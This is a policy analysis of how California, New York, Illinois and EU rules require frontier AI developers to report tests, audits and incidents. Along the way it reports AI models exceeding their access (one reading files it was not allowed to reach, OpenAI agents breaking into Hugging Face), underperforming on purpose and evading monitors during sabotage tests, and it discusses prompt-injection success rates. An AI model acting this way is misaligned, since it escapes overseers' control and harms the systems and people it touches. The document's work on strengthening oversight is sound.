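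The card covers the list and includes findings that a company aiming only to comply might have left out. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's systems to read files it wasn't supposed to reach.

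The contents pages have no heading for radiological or nuclear weapons, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk names both. That doesn't show a violation, because Anthropic only has to summarise the assessments it made under its framework. A developer may have good reasons for not assessing a risk separately, but nothing on the list requires it to state them.

Some of the conclusions are also hard to use. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. A transparency report should reveal this kind of change, but without numbers, a reader can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold.

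### Summaries of risk from internal use

A model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, so both state laws require large frontier developers to submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers send these summaries to Cal OES in California and to the DFS office in New York, by default every three months.

In California, the developer can replace the three-month reporting schedule with "another reasonable schedule" by writing to Cal OES. In the New York State Senate's text, the developer can only request another schedule, and the DFS office has to agree to it. If a company wanted to report once a year, New York could refuse, but California would have to argue that a yearly schedule is unreasonable, and its statute doesn't define "reasonable."

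Even the default is slow for a technology that changes this fast. A developer that starts using a model in-house on 2 January, and finds a week later that it can slip past the company's monitoring, might not have to include this in a summary until the end of March. (A serious enough event would count as a critical safety incident, which has a much shorter deadline.)

As with the transparency report, a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarise. But it would probably be violating its framework, which must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use.

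The public can't see the summaries, because both states exempt them from their public-records laws. Cal OES must also restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. New York's exemption refers to the wrong section of the act, apparently because the drafters copied California's wording and then moved the duty to another section, but a court would probably overlook the error.

New York's DFS office may share internal-use summaries with other parts of government and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. SB 53 has a similar clause for incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but it doesn't mention internal-use summaries. This omission is strange because California's attorney general enforces SB 53. A Cal OES official who read something alarming in a summary would need another legal basis for sharing it.

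### The EU's Model Report

Anthropic signed the Code, so it also owes the AI Office a Model Report on any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market. This document is confidential and much more demanding than a transparency report. Under Commitment 7 in the European Commission's text of the Code, it has to cover:

- how the model works, how its developer trained it, how people are expected to use it, and which principles and system prompt (standing instructions) guide its behaviour
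- why the systemic risks are acceptable, and how the developer decided to go ahead
- how the developer identified and estimated each risk, with all relevant test results
- every safeguard and its limitations, and the security measures against theft
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- how the developer plans to change the model over the next six months

The developer must also report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a training method that makes the model's written reasoning harder for humans to follow.

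The rules on test results are the most useful for checking a developer's work. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must explain how it ran and scored the test and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A score alone may not show whether a model failed a hacking test because it can't hack or because a software bug kept it from opening the files.

If a bug spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would have a 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, chance of including at least one spoiled run. With 30 samples, the chance would be about 96%. The AI Office can ask for more than five samples, and probably should for any result that matters to the decision.

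The developer must submit the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It can have up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office may therefore receive the full evidence as late as three weeks after the release. Even when the report is on time, the Office doesn't have to read or approve it before the model is released.

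A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as a serious incident, a near miss or a better testing method. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. This six-month rule may seldom matter at the current pace of releases. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out ten weeks after the card for version 5.1.

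Some models qualify for lighter treatment because they are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The reference model has normally had a full assessment, but the Code also accepts any model released before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the developer knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Lighter treatment makes sense for a small new model that is weaker than an old one, but a frontier release will rarely qualify.

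### How close a Model Report comes to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring one for offshore oil and gas platforms in the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case.

A Model Report has most of the same parts: a claim that the risks are acceptable, a "detailed justification" for that claim, and the evidence. The developer must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model. Most usefully, the developer must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

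For example, a developer might justify releasing a model by arguing that the model gives novices only a little help in the laboratory, that a filter blocks dangerous questions, and that thieves can't access the weights. It would then have to write down what would defeat this argument, such as a new trial in which novices do much better or a published jailbreak that gets past the filter. If such a jailbreak later appears, the developer can't easily claim that it makes no difference, because the company has already told the AI Office in writing that it would.

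However, the Code doesn't prescribe the form of the argument. A developer could submit 300 pages of results, conclude that the risks are acceptable, and leave the AI Office to work out which results support which part of that conclusion. The requirement for a "detailed justification" probably rules out the worst submissions of this kind. The bigger difference from the British system is that a model can go on sale before anyone has accepted the argument.

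Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the company's voluntary policy, looks more like a traditional safety case. Its main argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. They include the claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without Anthropic knowing, and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. A critic can challenge one claim and examine how that affects the others.

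The layout also helps readers notice when claims depend on each other. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance that a model has hidden, severe misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail, which makes the chance of both 0.8%. If the model is better at acting covertly than claimed, it could both fool the testers and get round the safeguards. The two figures might then really be 10% and 80%, and the combined chance 8%. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that the model's covert abilities may be stronger than it believes.

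### Rules for testing and record-keeping

Neither state law regulates how a developer tests its model. The developer has to follow its own framework, but if the framework is silent, an afternoon with a list of questions would do. The Code has an appendix on the subject, which requires evaluations to meet three standards:

- Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The sample must be large enough, for instance, and the model must not have seen the answers in training.
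- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data and methods.

The Code also has rules on elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. They must give the model the tools it is expected to have in real use and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. They must attack the safeguards as well as measure the model's abilities.

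Test teams need enough expertise, computing power and access to do this, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. The imaginary developer that gave three biologists two weeks would have allowed half of that, though the comparison is rough because the 20 days also cover designing the tests and analysing the results.

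A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release. It must also record its key decisions and its reasons for relying on particular methods. The material can be kept in different parts of the company as long as the signatory can compile it when the AI Office asks. In California and New York, the five-year rule for redacted material doesn't cover test logs, so a developer could delete them unless its framework or another law required it to keep them. If it did, an investigator would have trouble finding out what happened in the tests.

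### What each audience can see

The state rules on redaction are the same for transparency reports as for frameworks, but a developer will seldom need to redact a transparency report because a summary already leaves most things out. A developer that writes a paragraph about a failed test and then redacts it must justify the redaction, but it can leave the paragraph out without giving a justification unless the omission makes the summary misleading.

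| Evidence about a model | The public | State officials | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | A summary | The same summary | All relevant results, with samples |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | The same | A detailed justification and the conditions that would defeat it |
| Risk from internal use | Nothing | A periodic summary | An account of the model's uses, including in developing other models |
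| Redacted material | Usually a description and a reason | No express right to see it | Everything except what national security law requires the developer to remove |
| Older records | Nothing | No express right to see them | Detailed records, on request |

The entries in the table's second column are not entirely fixed. California's attorney general could presumably demand documents in an investigation, and New York's DFS office can consider extra reporting requirements. In the EU, the national security exception could affect evidence on nuclear weapons risk, because an American developer may need classified information to test for that risk properly.

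The Code requires signatories to publish a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it lets them leave out sensitive commercial information. CSET criticised this for limiting outside scrutiny. If a model is available in both the EU and California, people in the EU may learn more about it from the report California requires than from anything published under the Code.

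Confidential reporting lets a developer tell the AI Office exactly which questions get past its biological filter, details that would be reckless to publish. It also makes it easier for a company to admit weaknesses. The drawback is that the public has to trust a small group of officials to understand the reports and act on them.

### From test results to catastrophic risk

The AI Office could not measure catastrophic risk from test results alone, even if it had all of them. A biological test shows how a model did on particular tasks with particular prompts. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, a developer has to assume that the testers brought out the model's full ability, that the tasks resemble real weapons work, and that nobody will use the model in a way the tests didn't cover. The developer must also estimate how many people would try to cause harm.

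In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data" but still found them useful as a rough guide to which scenarios deserve the most attention. That use seems sensible, though ranking dangers is much easier than showing that the worst one is tolerable.

A success in a test tells us more than a failure. A model that breaks into a well-defended practice network can clearly do so, but if it fails, the testers may have used poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. A model that solves a task in 5% of attempts will probably fail if the testers try only once. Someone who can try 50 times and recognise a correct answer has a 92% chance of getting one (1 − 0.95^50).

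The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. But if each attempt has an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts won't be independent, and other safeguards may catch them, so the true chance could be much lower or higher.

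A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. It could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A model that can hide things when told to isn't necessarily inclined to hide them.

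But the ability alone makes other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better alignment, and it may well be. But if the monitors caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's, two equally misaligned models would produce the same result. The real drop in detection is probably smaller, since nobody told Astra to hide in these tasks, but the number of flags alone can't show whether Astra misbehaved less or was caught less often. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of these limits and noted that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

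Tests also cover only uses that someone anticipated. Vanschoren warns that fixed benchmarks can miss complex, unforeseen harms and that expert attackers may find ways around them, and recommends open-ended attacks by human testers and continued monitoring after release. The Code requires both. These measures make finding an unexpected danger more likely, but a few weeks of testing can't reproduce what millions of users will try.

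Finally, developers have to decide what to do with an ambiguous result. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the Tier 2 range on Anthropic's scale for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Those criticisms are fair, but they don't show that the model is safe. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cyber ability, it treated the model as if it did. The same approach would have put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 2. Manipulation is outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk, so the AI Office, rather than state regulators, can insist on an explanation, starting with the safety margin in the Model Report.

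## Checks by independent evaluators, auditors and regulators

Developers write their own system cards, Model Reports and internal-use summaries. Outsiders can check them either as auditors or as evaluators. An auditor looks at whether the company followed its procedures, mostly by reading records and interviewing staff, while an evaluator tests the model itself.

Suppose again that a framework promises three outside biologists two weeks with every new model. An auditor, who wouldn't need to know any biology, would ask for the contracts and access logs, find that the biologists had their two weeks and couldn't get the model to help, and report that the company had kept its promise. An evaluator would send in a different team, perhaps with better prompts, and that team might get the model to help. The company would then have passed its audit even though its model is dangerous. It could also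 fail the audit with a harmless model, if the biologists had only four days with a model that is very bad at biology.

### No audits or outside tests in California and New York

Both state laws require a large frontier developer to describe how it uses third parties, in its framework and in each transparency report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and the New York State Senate's text uses the same phrase. Neither law requires an audit or an outside test, or expressly lets officials test a model.

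An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed this requirement, along with much else, shortly before passage to address opponents' concerns, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). The analysis doesn't identify who objected to the audits in particular. The bill also lost its whistleblower protections for contractors, which weakens outside checks a little further because the outside testers that a company hires are usually contractors.

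Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in November 2025 that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and the group fears that the state will act only in fairly egregious cases.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports this criticism. The Midas Project could make its allegation because OpenAI's system card described the company's safeguards and their limits. If OpenAI had omitted that description, the group would have had little to compare with the framework. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records wouldn't have depended on what the company chose to disclose, but would still have had to interpret an ambiguous table.

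New York's DFS office could close part of the gap by requiring developers to disclose who tested a model, for how long and with what access. Its power to add reporting requirements probably doesn't extend to ordering audits.

### External evaluators under the Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, but the developer can do this without outside help. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the Code also requires a signatory to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risk, with two exceptions.

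Under the Code, a signatory doesn't need independent evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it made a reasonable effort to find evaluators and failed. The Code gives a public call that stays open for 20 business days as an example of such an effort. A signatory that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the absence of independent evaluators in its Model Report.

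A developer could abuse the exception for failed searches by advertising for experts on nerve agents, offering a low fee and a contract that bans publishing anything, and reporting four weeks later that nobody suitable had applied. But the AI Office can ask to see the advertisement. Several outside groups already test models for the largest companies, so a frontier developer could hardly claim that it had found no evaluators at all. A claim that it had found none for harmful manipulation would be more believable, because hardly any good tests for that risk exist.

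Evaluators must know the subject, have experience of testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect the company's secrets. To count as independent, they must not depend on the developer financially or take orders from its managers, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how much income from a developer would make an evaluator dependent on it. A testing firm that earns 2% of its income from one developer is probably independent and one that earns 70% probably isn't, but many cases in between are unclear.

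How much an evaluator can learn from a test depends on their access to the model. An evaluator who has only the released version may find that it refuses to discuss pathogens. This shows that the safeguards held against that evaluator, but not what the model could do without them. The Code's examples of adequate access therefore include the version with the fewest safeguards and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An evaluator who reads the chain of thought may find that the model had detected that it was being tested.

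Other examples are logits (the raw scores a model gives each possible next token), activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) and gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter its output). Researchers can use these to look for signs that a model is holding back, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention this. A developer can still dispute which kinds of access are adequate for a given test.

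Outside evaluators have no veto, so a developer can go ahead despite a worrying report if it can justify doing so. But the developer must include the evaluators' report in its Model Report, so it can't easily hide worrying findings from the AI Office.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including to a version with few safeguards. They must not retaliate against evaluators who test it responsibly and publish what they find.

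### What the AI Office can demand and test

The EU can get information directly from developers instead of relying entirely on evaluators they picked. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation a developer must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. In an early use of this power, the AI Office sent formal requests to developers in August 2026.

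A request of this kind matters most for a company such as Meta, which hasn't signed the Code and so doesn't have to give the AI Office a Model Report. For a company that has signed, a request can fill gaps in the report. For example, an official who reads that a model failed a hacking test might ask for all the logs from that test instead of the five samples in the report.

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, as well as review documents about it. According to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's copy, the AI Office may do this to assess whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. A compliance evaluation therefore has to start with a request for information, but officials who fear that a model can help someone build a weapon can investigate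 that risk without first waiting for the developer to answer such a request.

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model. It can request access through an API, a connection that lets outside software use the model, or by other technical means, including access to source code. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reported that the draft rules also listed the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission has since adopted the rules as Implementing Regulation 2026/1755. With access to the weights, testers could retrain the model to stop refusing requests and see what it can do, rather than rely on the developer to supply a version that doesn't refuse.

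How useful these powers are depends on the skill of the people who exercise them. The AI Office has to compete for testers with companies that pay far more. Timing is also a problem, because a test that takes two months may finish just as the developer releases its next model.

Some of the expertise should come from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It began work on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). At least 80% of them must come from EU, European Economic Area or EFTA countries, and no country may have more than three members.

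The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. A third of its members, or 20 people, can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. The AI Office can start an investigation without an alert, and it doesn't have to act on one. Article 92 mentions an alert only as one particular reason to investigate, so TNW overstates its legal effect when it says an alert "switches on" the Commission's investigative powers.

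An alert may still matter politically, because officials who want to avoid a quarrel with an American company would find it awkward to ignore a written warning from their own scientists, especially if the danger later became real.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has adopted the kind of duty that California dropped. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. (The article also mentions a single audit under New York's law, but the rewritten RAISE Act doesn't require any.)

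Most of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats SB 53. The main addition, in section 10, requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party for an independent audit each year. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Illinois duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would have almost no record of compliance to examine.

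The audit covers compliance with section 10, which includes the duties to write, publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, send summaries of risk from internal use to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the audit covers it only to the extent that the framework does.

An auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer published. The developer can impose security rules, such as making the auditor read the material on its premises and restricting note-taking. Those rules are sensible for details of how to get past a biological filter, but they would be a nuisance for an auditor comparing hundreds of log entries with a framework.

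Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year so, as has long been true in financial auditing, an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

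It is unclear whether those officials can ever see the full report. One clause gives them access on request, but "with redactions". Another exempts any unredacted version in their possession from the public-records law, which suggests that the drafters expected them to have one. If the developer can redact its worst deviation before the attorney general reads the report, the audit is much less useful for enforcement.

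Even so, the audit would catch problems that outsiders now miss, such as a test that was supposed to last two weeks but lasted four days. But it would not catch a bad framework, as Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, pointed out to Dougherty. Wisor, who helped shape the bill, wants outside evaluators to judge the models' risks as a next step.

An audit also gives a developer a reason to keep its framework vague. The auditor has to describe any deviations from the framework, but the act doesn't require a list of the commitments that were too vague to check. Requiring one would be an easy improvement.

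Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law, but only if that law requires equivalent or stricter outside audits. This condition would not protect the audit requirement if Congress overrode the state laws, as the White House wants.

### California's voluntary system

Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. California's "new audit requirements", as *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) calls them, apply to auditors and the state.

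SB 813 creates a category of auditor called an independent verification organisation, which the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and procedures for recognition. (TNW's article mistakenly gives this as the deadline for certifying organisations.) The law expressly does not require companies to use such an organisation, or to undergo an audit, to develop or operate AI in California. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

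A developer might still want an audit in case it is sued over harm caused by its AI system. An audit under a recognised standard is relevant in such a lawsuit, though not conclusive. A company facing a claim for hundreds of millions of dollars might consider the audit well worth the fee.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the same agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors. An early draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version stops them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends.

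Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). This definition describes an audit of procedures, so a team that tests whether a model can design a pathogen probably isn't conducting a covered audit and wouldn't have to register. A developer could hire a verification organisation to run such a test, because the state will recognise these organisations for their skill in assessing risk.

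A more ambitious earlier version of SB 813, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, also counted an assessment against an "advanced safety standard" as a covered audit. It would have created a state commission alongside the verification organisations. In August, legislators removed the commission and the instructions to develop state safety standards. The software industry group BSA welcomed those changes in a letter but still called the scheme premature. OpenAI supported both California laws.

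| Law | Audit of whether the developer followed its procedures | Outside test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None required | None required |
| RAISE Act | None required | None required |
| AI Act and the Code | Signatories assess themselves each year, and the AI Office can check compliance | Required of signatories, with two exceptions; the AI Office can also run its own |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual, from 2028 | None required |
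| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary, but auditors must register from 2029 | Voluntary |

No law in the table requires developers to have both an outside audit and an outside test. A company that sells the same model in Illinois and the EU may have both. The Illinois auditor will check whether the company did what it promised, and the AI Office will receive the results of the outside test.

### Whether anybody can do the audits

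Industry groups object that there is no established profession to carry out these audits. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) argues that people who audit AI companies have no licences, certification criteria or widely recognised oversight standards, and predicts inconsistent or even meaningless results. The center's corporate advisory council includes Meta and Amazon. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that without national standards, private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

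The timetable partly supports this objection. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its audit duty begins on the same day that California's criteria for verification organisations are due, and California's registry may open a year later. Those who do the first Illinois audits will have to work out for themselves what a good audit of a safety framework looks like.

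Much of an auditor's work is close to what accounting firms already do when they examine a bank's internal controls. For example, an auditor might check whether three biologists had two weeks of access, or whether a committee met before a release. A firm would need some AI specialists to understand the records, and Illinois requires it to have them. When an auditor's decision is subjective, the cause will usually be a vague framework, and a developer worried about being misread can write a clearer one.

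Auditing standards also usually come after the legal requirement to be audited. Congress began requiring public companies to have independent audits in the 1930s, before American auditors had formally agreed on standards. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because the country already had thousands of licensed accountants. Far fewer people could test a frontier model for biological risk, and a legal duty to hire them won't produce many more by 2028.

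In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people, organisations and methods for checking developers' claims. They put more weight on building this capacity than on any single mandate. SB 813 and AB 1405 are a start, since a recognised evaluator is more useful than an unknown one even if nobody has to hire it.

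Under SB 53, Cal OES receives summaries and incident reports, but the statute doesn't expressly let it inspect a developer's records or run tests. Without such a right, even an office with excellent staff would have to ask the developer for access. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues are therefore generous to the statute when they also describe its approach as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims".

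The careers of the report's contributors show how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one has moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves aren't a reason to distrust the report. Rules that strictly separated evaluators from developers would also exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

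METR's inquiry into the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best example so far of these problems. According to TNW, the inquiry took six days instead of the planned two and used about $400,000 worth of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is 0.08% of a year's revenue for a company making $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, but it would cover several people's salaries at a nonprofit or a small state office.

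The credits paid for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read through the activity of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At one minute per message, one person could have read them all in about 1,170 hours, or roughly seven months of full-time work. METR would have needed about two dozen readers to finish in six working days. These estimates exclude everything the agents did besides sending messages.

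The investigators relied on the model even though a version of it had taken part in the incident, and they couldn't rule out that it had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because AI had done so much of the reading. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

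Spot checks by people would help with careless mistakes but not much with lies. If the model misdescribed 2% of the messages at random, a person who checked 200 random messages would have a 98% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.98^200). But if the model misdescribed only the 20 most incriminating messages out of 70,000, the same check would have about a 6% chance of finding one. Investigators can do better by concentrating on the messages that look most important, as long as they don't let the suspect model choose which ones to check.

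METR could have avoided some of this by using another company's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's system process its confidential records. To avoid that, METR could have run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The best of those models are weaker and might have missed more, but they would have had no connection with the incident.

OpenAI was therefore the subject of the inquiry, the maker of the main tool and the source of the credits. This doesn't mean it influenced the findings. The Code requires developers to give some evaluators free access, because few could otherwise afford it. The Illinois rules for auditors would probably allow the arrangement too, since they let a developer pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

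The bigger threat to METR's independence is that OpenAI could have refused to cooperate. SB 53 gave METR no right to see the agents' records, and OpenAI could have stopped providing credits after the two planned days. An evaluator that depends on a company this way has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody mentions it.

One solution is for developers to pay while a regulator chooses the investigator. If ten developers each contributed $400,000 a year, a state could afford ten inquiries of this size, and no developer would pay directly for its own. New York's RAISE Act already charges large frontier developers, and Illinois has a similar charge, but both cover only the cost of administering the law. Legislators would probably have to say expressly that this includes testing and investigation. The regulator would also need the right to demand the model and the records, which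 currently only the AI Office clearly has.

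## Incident reports, tested on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Frameworks, model tests and audits mostly cover dangers somebody has already thought of. An incident can reveal a danger the developer never considered, or one it thought unlikely. Outsiders may also notice the incident first. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, Hugging Face's security team stopped them before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

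A duty to report incidents can therefore give regulators evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's forecasts, but only if the law covers the right events. According to California's emergency services office, the Hugging Face break-in wasn't covered.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a critical safety incident in the same words. The State of California's text lists four kinds:

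- Someone gets into a frontier model's weights without authorisation, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

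The injury doesn't have to be serious, and one victim is enough. If a developer loses control of a model and someone breaks a wrist as a result, the developer has to report it. But if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody gets hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. It might become one later if the stolen model injures someone and the developer can trace the injury to the theft.

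The entry on catastrophic risk requires much more harm. The statute defines catastrophic risk by harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage, so the more natural reading is that the risk materialises only when the harm exceeds one of those figures. If a model helped someone build a weapon that could have killed 500 people but killed three, that harm would be too small on this reading, though one could argue that the risk materialised when the weapon went off.

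That leaves deception as the only kind of incident that a developer must report before anyone gets hurt. Even then, the duty applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and someone who works for the developer judges that first.

Earlier bills and drafts covered more incidents. A late change to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm", according to the California Legislature's analysis. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have required reports of some events that only increased the risk of critical harm, including theft of model weights and a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested.

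### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident occurs when an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

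The EU threshold is far lower than California's for most kinds of harm. A single death is enough, and serious property damage counts with no minimum in euros. But the definition requires harm and doesn't mention cyberattacks.

The same definition applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the makers of those systems have a separate reporting duty. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on that duty, from September 2025, explicitly excludes general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template for models with systemic risk.

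Commitment 9 of the Code specifies most of what Article 55 leaves open. It sets reporting deadlines for each of the Act's harms and adds one for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. The text doesn't require the breach to injure anyone, so a breach seems reportable even if it causes none of the harms in the Act. A developer might object that the Code can't extend the Act, because the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions. But a signatory could then leave stolen weights unreported until someone misused them, which would defeat much of the purpose of the breach deadline.

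The Code also defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report near misses separately, but a report on a serious incident must include any pattern of near misses that seems connected to it.

### How quickly developers must report

| Law | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
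| RAISE Act | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
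| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| The Code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | The same |

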